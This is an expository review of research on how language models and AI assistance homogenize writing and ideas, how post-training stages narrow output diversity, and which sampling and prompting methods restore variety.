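Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied style in more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. They observed how published writing changed after the release of ChatGPT and also ran a rewriting experiment, the only one of the two methods that can isolate a model's effect.

The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT. They scored the complexity of the writing in each text and compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting. The table gives the change in variance for two of the prompts, calculated from the reported variances.

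| Model and prompt | Papers | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, correct syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, correct syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, correct syntax and grammar | +23% (not significant) | −24% |

Sourati and colleagues summarise the reductions as 21% to 50%. Ten of the twelve combinations show a significant reduction, and one shows an increase. That increase is not significant on the main test, but the confidence interval for the ratio of the variances excludes 1, so it may be real. Even correcting grammar, which is about the lightest help a model can give, made the writing more uniform in most cases.

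The rewritten texts kept their meaning, with 87% scoring above 0.95 in cosine similarity to the originals. The texts in this experiment therefore converged in style rather than content. The finding covers only complexity, though, and equally complex texts can still differ in vocabulary, rhythm or humour.

Writing style also carries information about the writer, and rewriting removed some of it. Sourati and colleagues trained programs on original texts to predict traits such as the author's age group, gender, political affiliation or personality, then applied them to rewritten versions. The programs' F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, fell from 0.694 to 0.623 for gender (guessing gives 0.495) and from 0.351 to 0.260 for age group (guessing gives 0.244). The programs therefore lost about a third of their advantage over guessing for gender and 85% of it for age group.

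After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the programs more often misjudged the authors as older, male or Democrats. Programs trained on rewritten texts might recover some of the lost information, so the experiment probably overstates how much is permanently lost.

The observational part covers 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts, all starting in 2018. Sourati and colleagues calculated the variance in complexity for each month and tested whether it changed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. After the release, variance declined significantly more steeply in all three datasets. But only the news articles showed an immediate drop, and variance among the abstracts had already been falling before the release.

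The researchers also estimated the share of each month's writing that came from models and tested whether that share predicted later variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news articles. The Reddit test uses data from the previous 20 months in a series of only 83 months, which leaves 21 degrees of freedom, so it could easily fit chance patterns.

These trends are consistent with the rewriting experiment's results, but changes in who posts on a forum or what editors accept could also produce them. In the study of college applicants' personal statements described earlier, however, wording became more varied after ChatGPT's release, while ideas became less varied. A set of texts can use a wider vocabulary and still be more uniform in complexity, so "style" may be too broad a category for a single conclusion.

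### The average effect, and what remains afterwards

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) provides the most comprehensive estimate, from a meta-analysis of 61 effects in 19 studies of people creating things with AI. Effects from the same study are not independent, so de Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level model, which separates sampling error from differences within and between studies.

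*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper, reports a small but significant homogenization effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random text written with AI would be more similar to the rest of its group than a random text written without AI is to its own group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect held up in sensitivity analyses, and publication bias did not explain it.

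An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger loss of diversity. It reviewed 28 studies with 8,214 participants and estimated that AI assistance improved creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations but reduced diversity by 0.86. By the same calculation, that reduction corresponds to 73% instead of 59%. De Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate probably deserves more weight because they searched specifically for studies of homogenization and included newer ones. Both estimates are far below the differences of about four standard deviations between GPT-4's product ideas and students'. The formula above predicts a gap in this direction, but the gap's size is hard to interpret because those large values came partly from averaging each idea's similarity over the whole pool.

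The effect also varied by task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that it was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation. There was no strong evidence of differences between open-ended divergent thinking, writing and visual art. People may rely more on suggestions when a problem is specific, or the suggestions may be more repetitive. The average of 0.334 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular task.

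A few of the studies compared published essays or artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and together they show a small but significant loss of diversity outside the laboratory. Others gave people a new creative task after they had worked with a model. Their later work was also more alike, which suggests that the effect carries over to work done without AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer liken the general pattern to fixation, in which seeing examples limits what people think of afterwards.

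The evidence for carry-over is tentative because it comes from few studies, and it doesn't show how long any effect lasts. If it does last, human baselines collected now might be narrower than those from before 2022, even if people wrote every word themselves. Attention checks and bans on copying can stop participants from using a chatbot during a study, but they can't undo the influence of earlier use.

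### Experiments in which diversity survived

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) found that seeing many ideas from ChatGPT made people's own ideas more diverse as a group, but individually no more creative. Seeing only a few had no such effect. More than 800 people from over 40 countries looked at example ideas before coming up with one of their own. The examples came from earlier participants or from ChatGPT, and the researchers varied how many came from ChatGPT.

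This result seems to contradict Doshi and Hauser's, but the control groups differed. Doshi and Hauser's control group saw no ideas, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' saw ideas from other people, which can also cause fixation. The two results are compatible if seeing any examples makes people's ideas more alike and ChatGPT's examples did so less than those of earlier participants. ChatGPT's examples may also have included uncommon ideas, which can raise diversity when people take up only some of them, as the formula shows.

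*Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026) tested whether more varied suggestions prevent the loss of diversity. The researchers repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 story plots that a model had written as ten different personas, after checking that the plots were diverse. People who received these plots wrote stories about as diverse as those of people who received none, and there was some evidence of greater diversity among those who received a single plot.

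The result supports the idea that repetitive suggestions, rather than suggestions in general, cause convergence. But failing to find a loss is weaker evidence than finding one, especially since the original loss was small. The researchers also supplied the variety themselves by distributing personas among the writers, and no one does this for ordinary users who each ask a chatbot for a plot.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a writing process that a model can run alone and adds a person to it. The study divided the writing of a short story into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. Each contributor saw the writing prompt and the previous stage's output. People filled every role for some stories, GPT-4 Turbo filled every role for others, and for the rest a person took one role and the model took the others. After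 exclusions, the study had 427 versions of stories, with contributions from 333 people.

Diversity here is one minus the average similarity between stories written to the same prompt.

| Who worked on the story | Diversity |
|---|---|
| People at every stage | 0.53 |
| A person revised, the model did the rest | 0.401 |
| A person planned, the model did the rest | 0.358 |
| A person wrote the draft, the model did the rest | 0.278 |
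| A person reviewed, the model did the rest | 0.214 |
| The model at every stage | 0.19 |

The four middle values are for the final version of each story, while the first and last appear to cover all three versions. The paper's text lists 0.401 under reviewing, but its other results show that it belongs to revising.

Having a person only give feedback made no significant difference to diversity. When a person wrote the plan and the model did everything afterwards, the stories recovered about half of the diversity gap between the model and people. Human drafts started out about as diverse as model drafts based on human plans, but the model's revisions reduced their diversity by 0.076, compared with 0.04 for the stories with human plans. Having a person revise preserved the most diversity, which is unsurprising because the person revised twice and made the final changes.

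Separate raters judged the all-model stories more creative than the all-human ones (5.10 vs. 4.35 on a seven-point scale). Li and colleagues conclude that human planning offers the best balance because it kept the model's level of creativity, whereas human revision lowered it. The claim about revision is less certain, because human-revised stories averaged 4.54, which did not differ significantly from the scores of all-model stories or stories with human plans after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 21 to 24 complete chains per condition, the study may have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

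Li and colleagues had Grok 4.6 label how each contribution changed the story in the all-human and all-model chains. In the human chains, about 14% of the operations removed an element of the story and 8% changed an element's role or identity. In the model chains, 44% only reworded an element and 10% added detail to one. Two model chains written to the same prompt independently produced a plot about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as a replacement for his lost daughter, and revision left one of these plots essentially unchanged. The later stages mostly keep whatever story they receive, which would explain why plans matter so much in these chains.

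The settings Li and colleagues used may have made the model look more repetitive. They ran GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, at a temperature of 0.5 and with the same random seed for every call. When they raised the temperature to 1 and changed the seed for each call, its stories became more diverse but were still less diverse than people's. They also excluded a story about a dragon and a world without pain, which several participants had submitted in different chains, because they suspected it came from an outside source. If those participants had thought of it independently, excluding it would make the human stories look more varied than they were.

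## Where in training the narrowing arises

In Padmakumar and He's experiment, essays became more alike when people wrote with InstructGPT but not when they wrote with a base model, which suggests that post-training makes models repetitive. Post-training usually has three stages. Developers first train the base model on demonstrations, or requests paired with good answers. In preference training, they take pairs of answers to the same request and train the model to make the one raters preferred more probable. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs directly instead of first training a reward model to predict the ratings. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that earn a reward, such as a maths solution that a program confirms is correct.

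### How much diversity each stage removes

Karouzos and colleagues could measure every stage because the developers of the open Olmo 3 models released a saved version after each one. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included writing stories for Reddit prompts. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers and averaged the difference in meaning between every pair. Two series, Think and Instruct, went through all three stages. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly.

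The table shows the share of the base model's diversity that remained after each training stage. The story figures are calculated from the reported distances, which start at 0.540 for the base model.

| Series and task | After demonstrations | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
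| Think, stories | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Instruct, stories | 51% | 42% | 37% |

On average, almost all of the Think models' loss of diversity came from training on demonstrations, while preference training caused a substantial part of the Instruct models' loss. On stories, demonstrations accounted for most of the loss in both series (88% in Think and 78% in Instruct).

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the series to the training data. Think's demonstrations came from only two models, while Instruct's came from several sources. Preference training then had little diversity left to remove from Think, because its preferred and rejected answers were both already close to the most common one.

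This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is not a controlled test because the two sets of demonstrations also differ in other ways. The Instruct series branches off from Think after the demonstration stage, so its 51% on stories is a rise from 44%. Broader demonstrations seem to have helped stories less than other kinds of answer. Training on them recovered about an eighth of the story diversity that Think's demonstrations had removed, compared with a median of 40% across all tasks.

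A larger model shows a similar pattern on poems. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested saved versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper mainly about a prompting method for restoring variety. The mean pairwise distance between the model's poems was 0.454 for the base version, 0.208 after training on demonstrations and 0.108 after DPO. Training on demonstrations accounted for 71% of the total drop, but DPO still nearly halved the distance that remained.

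In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) compared training stages on 100 requests from Infinity-Chat, with 50 answers to each. They left base models out of this comparison because those models need special prompts to give usable answers.

| Average similarity | After demonstrations | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
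| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues emphasise that the answers are already very similar after training on demonstrations. This is convincing for Olmo 3 but less so for Tülu 3, whose similarity scores of 0.71 and 0.73 are close to the floor of roughly 0.7. DPO then reduced the distance between Tülu 3's answers by about a third.

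Other work attributes the whole loss to the preference stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which training on demonstrations preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Liu used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the same questions, Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern in their Instruct model, which kept 93% of the base model's diversity after demonstrations and 45% after DPO. But their Think model had already fallen to 34% after demonstrations. Studies can therefore disagree about which stage reduces diversity most because they use different models or tasks.

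Reinforcement learning had little effect on story diversity in either series. Karouzos and colleagues also tested six models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and these kept 97% to 101% of the base model's diversity. However, a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, as expected if neither were better. None of the rewards was for good storytelling, so these models don't show what such a reward would do.

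By contrast, the judge preferred the fully trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Their Vendi score, the effective number of different stories in a sample of 16, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Because of the similarity floor, these scores probably understate the number of distinct stories, but the decline is large.

The win rate may be somewhat inflated because the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, was also a language model. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that model judges favour text they find easy to predict, and that one such judge preferred typical AI style to less predictable human writing. Much of the improvement is probably real, though, because a base model often fails to follow a request at all.

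Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1. At 1, the base model's stories would probably have been more varied and less coherent, so the loss of variety after training could look larger. The low temperature does not by itself explain why the trained models repeat themselves, since Fortier and colleagues sampled at 1 and still found very similar answers. They also found about the same similarity in the larger Olmo 3 model, which is some reason to think the pattern isn't limited to small models.

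Writing out reasoning accounts for only a small part of the lost variety. When Karouzos and colleagues made the final Think model skip its reasoning, the distance between its stories rose from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half of the base model's 0.540. Similarly, Parikh found that most models gave more conventional one-word answers when they reasoned first.

### Removed errors and lost alternatives

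Diversity can fall because a model has improved. If a base model makes five different mistakes on a maths problem and a trained model solves it every time, the trained model's answers are less varied but more useful. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing on six tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured the average distance between all 16 answers to each prompt, then between only the correct ones.

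Suppose training reduces the distance between all answers from 0.40 to 0.20, a fall of 0.20, and the distance between correct answers from 0.30 to 0.18, a fall of 0.12. Then 60% of the lost diversity is real narrowing, and the other 40% comes from removing errors.

Real narrowing made up 83% of the loss of diversity on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on maths problems, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. So the two common views of this loss, that it is harmful and that it is only quality control, are each right for some tasks.

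Stories have no correct answers, so this method can't separate the failures removed from the good alternatives lost. Some of the base model's variety may come from failures, such as text that drifts off the prompt or never becomes a story. Its low variety of wording, mentioned earlier, may mean that many of its texts kept repeating the same phrases. If so, the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 overstates how many good alternatives disappeared.

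A fairer comparison would have readers discard the failed stories from both models and then measure the diversity of the rest. Until someone does this, the instruction-following test is probably the closest evidence, because its answers are also prose and many different answers can be correct. Most of the diversity lost in that test was real narrowing, so much of the loss in stories is likely real too.

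### Whether base models already favour the same answers

Fortier and colleagues argue that models acquire their favourite answers in pretraining and that demonstrations only reveal and amplify them. To test this, they trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general requests and answers, plus 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". They included the metaphors only to teach the format, so none was about the five topics tested afterwards or used an image that might influence the answers on those topics.

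They then asked the model for 100 metaphors about each topic. One image was clearly the most common for four of the topics: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Metaphors for hope were more varied. In a version of the experiment that retrained all the model's weights, the reported changes imply that rivers made up about 57% of the metaphors for time. Since no river appeared in the 30 metaphors, this tendency must have come mostly from pretraining.

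Next, they added one metaphor for each topic to the training data, using the same request as in the later test. The image in that metaphor then made up 48% to 92% of the answers if it was the topic's most common image, but only 1% to 12% if it was the sixth most common. The model did not pick up food metaphors, such as "Time is a sandwich", at all. After training on the sandwich metaphor, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

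Demonstrations did introduce the sandwich metaphor when Fortier and colleagues repeated it five to seven times, so their conclusion that demonstrations can amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong. The repeats made up less than 1% of the training examples but about a sixth of the metaphors.

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) examines why current models so often write about a lighthouse keeper named Elias, although the name is uncommon in literature, on the web and even in post-training data. Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, only about 3,053 (3.8%) included Elias or one of the other unusual words in this pattern. Hamilton and Mimno found that these stories had a disproportionate influence on what Olmo 3 writes, though it remains unclear why. Post-training can apparently establish a favourite that pretraining would not have predicted.

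Fortier and colleagues also tested base models, which have had no further training. With a plain prompt that began "Here is a metaphor about time", the models compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. The answers became much more alike when the prompt opened with three well-known metaphors, and most alike when it opened with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's reply might. The table shows the most common image when the prompt used the assistant opening.

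| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

These results show that a base model can be as repetitive as an assistant, but not that it covers a narrower range than human writing does. A list that opens with three clichés will probably continue with a fourth, so a model that imitates people well should produce one. In a further test, 99% of the answers compared time to a river or a thief when the examples were conventional. With less conventional examples, 29% did, and the remaining answers used 26 other images.

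The problem with the assistant opening is that the base models may have learned how assistants answer from recent web text, which contains a great deal of chatbot output. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why Qwen3 converged with less prompting. If so, the preference would have reached the base model through pretraining but originated in the post-training of earlier models.

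### Whether the two accounts conflict

Karouzos and colleagues find that most of the loss of diversity occurs in post-training, while Fortier and colleagues trace it to pretraining. Both can be right because the first study measures how often a model gives each kind of answer, and the second examines which answers the model already favours in a particular context.

Suppose a base model imitates an assistant in a fifth of its answers and other writers in the rest. The assistant's answers match Pool B from the earlier example, with the river at 80% and twenty rare images at 1% each. The other writers' answers match Pool A, with ten equally common images, including the river. Overall, the base model uses the river 24% of the time, and its effective number of ideas is about 11. If training makes it always answer as the assistant, the river rises to 80% and the effective number falls to 3.0, although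 the model has learned no new image. Opening the prompt with an assistant's greeting could have the same effect without any training.

Training can also change which answer is the favourite, which does not fit this picture. With the assistant opening, Olmo 3 7B's base model usually called time a thief. Fortier and colleagues print one sample answer from the same model after each of three stages of post-training, and all three call time a river. Three answers are a small sample, but this result would be unlikely if the thief were still the favourite. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model has several competing favourites, and that training and prompts determine which one appears.

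The two papers disagree about what developers should change. Karouzos and colleagues recommend demonstrations from more varied sources, whereas Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied demonstrations would directly solve the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) at least partly supports the first view. It finds that training on demonstrations can make a model's output more or less varied, depending on the model and the data, and can move its diversity towards a target whether that diversity starts out too low or too high.

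The Olmo 3 stories are less encouraging. Instruct's broader demonstrations recovered some diversity, but after preference training and reinforcement learning its stories were no more varied than Think's. Neither paper tests the recommendation directly, which would require training copies of one base model on sets of demonstrations that differ only in how many people or models wrote them.

### Why preference training would favour familiar text

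Zhang, Yu and colleagues offer an explanation for the part of the narrowing that comes from preference training. If raters slightly prefer familiar text to equally good but unusual text, training will concentrate the model's answers on the familiar ones. They call the raters' preference "typicality bias".

They model the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π₀(y|x)

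Here r_true is the answer's true quality, π₀(y|x) is the answer's probability under the base model, used as a proxy for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. The paper's version also includes a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out below.

Preference training looks for a new distribution π that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the starting one. A standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the KL divergence, serves as a penalty with weight β:

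maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The solution multiplies each original probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Inserting the biased reward turns its second term into another power of π₀:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same and cancels. Only the power remains, and its exponent is above 1 whenever raters have the bias.

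If α equals β, then γ is 2 and training squares the original probabilities, then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose three equally good story ideas start at 50%, 30% and 20%. Their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 11%. If γ were 3, they would be about 78%, 17% and 5%. Training has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that the change becomes part of the model.

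The power applies to whole texts rather than to ideas, which can make the effect on ideas much larger. Suppose two ideas each have a 50% share, but the first always appears in the same words and the second appears in ten equally likely versions at 5% each. Squaring each text's share gives 0.25 for the first idea and 10 × 0.0025 = 0.025 for the second, so the first idea's share rises to 91%. Ideas that people express in many different ways would lose the most share.

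Zhang, Yu and colleagues checked whether raters have the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, matching answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

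If each word or piece of a word in one answer were on average 2.7 times as probable as in another, equally correct answer, raters would prefer the first answer about 64% to 66% of the time. But predictable answers may also be clearer or better organised, so some of the measured bias may be a preference for good writing. HelpSteer's correctness ratings are also weak evidence of whether readers prefer familiar stories.

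The estimates also can't directly replace α in the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the total for the whole text. For a 100-token answer, the equivalent α would be 100 times smaller. With β set to 0.1 for illustration, γ would then be 1.06 instead of 6.7, and shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would barely change. HelpSteer therefore provides evidence for the direction of the bias but not for how much narrowing it causes.

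If human raters favour predictable text, collecting more ratings would not remove the bias, because it would be a real preference rather than random error, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out. Replacing the raters with models might not help either. GPT judges already supplied some of the preference data for Olmo 3's Instruct series, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable writing. If model judges do favour such text, they may have learned to do so mainly in pretraining.

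Typicality bias can directly explain only the loss of diversity during preference training, which is 10% to 15% of the total loss in Olmo 3's stories and 29% in Tülu 3's poems. It might also contribute indirectly to the much larger loss from training on demonstrations, because models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of them. But the bias acts by raising the probabilities of equally good answers to a power, which never changes which answer is the most common. It therefore can't turn a rare name like Elias into a favourite, though it can make a model mention a river even more often.

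## What restores diversity when text is generated

Retraining a model is expensive, and usually only its developer can do it. But any user can reword the prompt, and many can also change the sampling settings or combine several models. Most of these changes raise measured diversity, but few of the studies check the effect on quality.

### Temperature and min-p

Raising the temperature makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often, so it should bring out ideas that the model rarely produces. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on their college-product task. They had it write lists of ideas, drew 100 ideas at random and measured diversity as one minus the mean pairwise similarity. Diversity was 0.618 at a temperature of 0, 0.626 at 0.5 and 0.679 at 1, compared with 0.773 for the students. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 therefore closed about 40% of the gap to the students,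 and most of that gain came above 0.5.

At temperatures above 1, the output often became nonsensical, like the gibberish in the metaphor experiment, because temperature acts on tokens and raising it makes broken sentences more likely along with unusual ideas. Suppose ten tokens would continue a sentence sensibly and share 99.9% of the probability equally, while 10,000 others would ruin it and share the remaining 0.1% equally. The chance of a bad token is 0.1% at a temperature of 1, 9% at 1.5 and 50% at 2.

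Min-p is meant to make high temperatures usable. It drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. In the example at a temperature of 2, each sensible token has a probability of about 5%. With the fraction set to 0.1, the cutoff is 0.5%, so min-p drops the bad tokens, which have a probability of 0.005% each. But the rule can remove unusual ideas too. If the program applies the temperature first, these settings drop any token that was originally less than a hundredth as likely as the most likely token.

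Jiang and colleagues tested min-p with these settings. Extreme repetition became rarer, but they took the remaining similarity as a sign that models converge even under sampling designed for diversity. With min-p, 61% of similarities were above 0.8, compared with 79% for ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. These figures may not be strictly comparable, because the paper describes the first as covering pairs of answers and the second as covering averages for each request. If they are comparable, the change in settings reduced similarity somewhat, though the cause may be the higher temperature rather than min-p.

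Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that min-p raises diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. They rely on an earlier reanalysis, also led by Schaeffer, of human ratings that min-p's developers had collected. According to that reanalysis, the developers had left out a third of the scores from their first evaluation. Neither that evaluation nor a second one showed min-p beating ordinary sampling on quality, diversity or the trade-off between them.

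This is a good reason not to treat min-p as a strong test of what sampling can do, but it doesn't prove that min-p has no effect. Schaeffer also led both critiques, so they are not independent.

### Rewording the prompt

A prompt can ask for something unusual without making every token less predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues compared "Write a metaphor about" a topic with five rewordings, using the same 12 topics and 15 models as in their main analysis and 50 answers from each model. They chose the rewordings before seeing any results:

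- The simplest asked for a "creative" metaphor.
- Another asked for an original, memorable one without clichés.
- A third told the model to draw on an unexpected domain and offered bonus points for creativity.
- The poet prompt told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.
- The last told the model to consider what most language models would write, then deliberately do something else.

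All five prompts raised the average diversity within each model and in the pooled answers, on all three embedding measures. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising Rao's quadratic entropy for the pooled answers from 0.341 to 0.443 and their effective rank from 44 to 120. Effective rank is the number of equally important directions that would give the same entropy as the embeddings' actual spread across directions. The poet prompt's answers were about 26% shorter than the originals, so longer answers don't explain the gain.

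The 30% rise in Rao's quadratic entropy is better evidence that the answers moved apart than the near-tripling of effective rank. Effective rank counts the directions in which answers differ, without regard to how far they spread. Under the original prompt, the topic of time ranked among the most diverse of the twelve on this measure, although most of its metaphors used a river, because the small differences between those metaphors pointed in many directions.

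To see whether the answers also contained more distinct ideas, the researchers had Claude Fable 5 assign each answer to one core idea. It labelled 100 answers per topic for the original prompt and two of the rewordings, and the researchers repeated this with a second sample.

| Measure | Original prompt | Poet prompt | "Do something else" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common idea, share of classifiable answers | 48% | 34% | 35% |
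| Most common idea, share of all answers | 39% | 18% | 20% |
| Number of ideas with at least 10 answers | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The most common idea clearly became less frequent, but neither count of ideas rose significantly. The share of answers that fitted none of the counted ideas rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%.

These results can all be true because an idea counted only if at least 10 of the 100 answers expressed it. Suppose the original prompt produces 40 rivers, 20 thieves, 20 weavers and 20 images that appear once each, and a reworded prompt replaces 20 of the rivers with 20 more one-off images. The river's share of the classifiable answers falls from 50% to 33%, and the average distance between answers rises because fewer of them match. The number of distinct images almost doubles, from 23 to 43, but the count of ideas stays at three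 because each new image appears only once. The effective number of ideas rises only slightly, from 2.8 to 3.0.

The same figures would appear if the 20 changed answers were muddled versions of old images that the labeller couldn't place. The test compared only 12 topics, so it could easily have missed a real increase from 3.3 to 4.0. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues provide some evidence for the less optimistic reading, since asking for novelty in the system prompt helped only marginally on their NoveltyBench test.

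A new prompt may replace one common idea with another. If every model told to avoid the river picks a thief, the answers have changed without becoming more varied. Something like this may explain why the rewordings did little to separate the models. On Rao's measure, only the unexpected-domain prompt moved the models' average answers farther apart, by 4%, while the other four brought them 3% to 12% closer together. Effective rank between models rose slightly, so the average answers spread in more directions but not over a wider area.

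Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure the quality of the metaphors. A poet who avoids clichés may write better metaphors or only stranger ones, and readers would have to judge which.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias, the user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. A program then draws one answer at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this sample prompt: "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The model might return a first joke with a probability of 0.35, a second with 0.25 and three others sharing the remaining 0.40.

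The method should help because a model that always gives its most typical answer would repeat the same joke when asked for one, but would list different jokes when asked for a distribution. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly for one answer. Part of that gain could come simply from asking for a list.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with prompts that ask for many answers but no probabilities. The table shows coverage on simple questions when the models could give up to 100 answers.

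| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own list prompt | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| The same prompt with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| System prompt without probabilities | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

The study concludes that verbalized sampling does no better than the study's plain list prompt. Adding probabilities to the plain prompt helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o. The original verbalized sampling prompt beat the matching system prompt without probabilities, clearly for Llama and barely for GPT-4o, but the plain list prompt beat both. So the probabilities seem to matter less than the rest of the prompt. The test questions are much simpler than writing a story, so the test doesn't refute the results on creative writing.

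Stated probabilities are more useful to someone who wants a realistic distribution than to someone who wants variety. If a model lists five metaphors and assigns the river 60%, sampling by those probabilities returns the river 60% of the time, while picking evenly from the list returns it 20% of the time. The probabilities may still carry information about people, as they did in the CogGym experiments. Listing answers also makes the output longer, since the model writes five for every one the user keeps.

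### Changes to brainstorming

*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) compared many prompts for generating product ideas with GPT-4 and found that step-by-step prompting, known as chain-of-thought, came closest to the diversity of human groups. Terwiesch and colleagues have since repeated the test with GPT-4o and added several other methods, comparing equally large random samples of ideas from each.

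| Source of ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four vendors, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with varied student personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems taken from students' ideas | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with a design constraint | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o after reading a Shakespeare sonnet | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, standard prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, after making each idea bolder twice | 0.575 |
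| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

The pool of ideas from four vendors' models came closest to human diversity. It contained 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Its score was an estimated 0.010 below the students', with an interval from 0.022 below to 0.002 above, and the difference was not significant.

Pooling the four models' ideas raised the score only 0.007 above that of GPT-4 Turbo alone (0.756), but 0.027 above the four models' average. About a quarter of the pairs in the pool come from the same model, so the scores imply that two ideas from different models were about 0.772 apart on average. That is almost exactly the distance between two students' ideas, which is surprising because different models gave similar answers in other studies.

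The pool may still lack many of the students' ideas, because average distance barely changes when rare ideas are lost. The verbal fluency test counted distinct words, and pooled models produced far fewer of them than people did.

The lowest score, 0.452, shows how much the procedure matters. In a separate session, GPT-4o has no access to its earlier ideas and tends to repeat them. Separate sessions also best match how the human pool arose, since many students each contributed a few ideas. Comparing people with a single long list therefore understates how much a model repeats itself when many users each ask for one idea.

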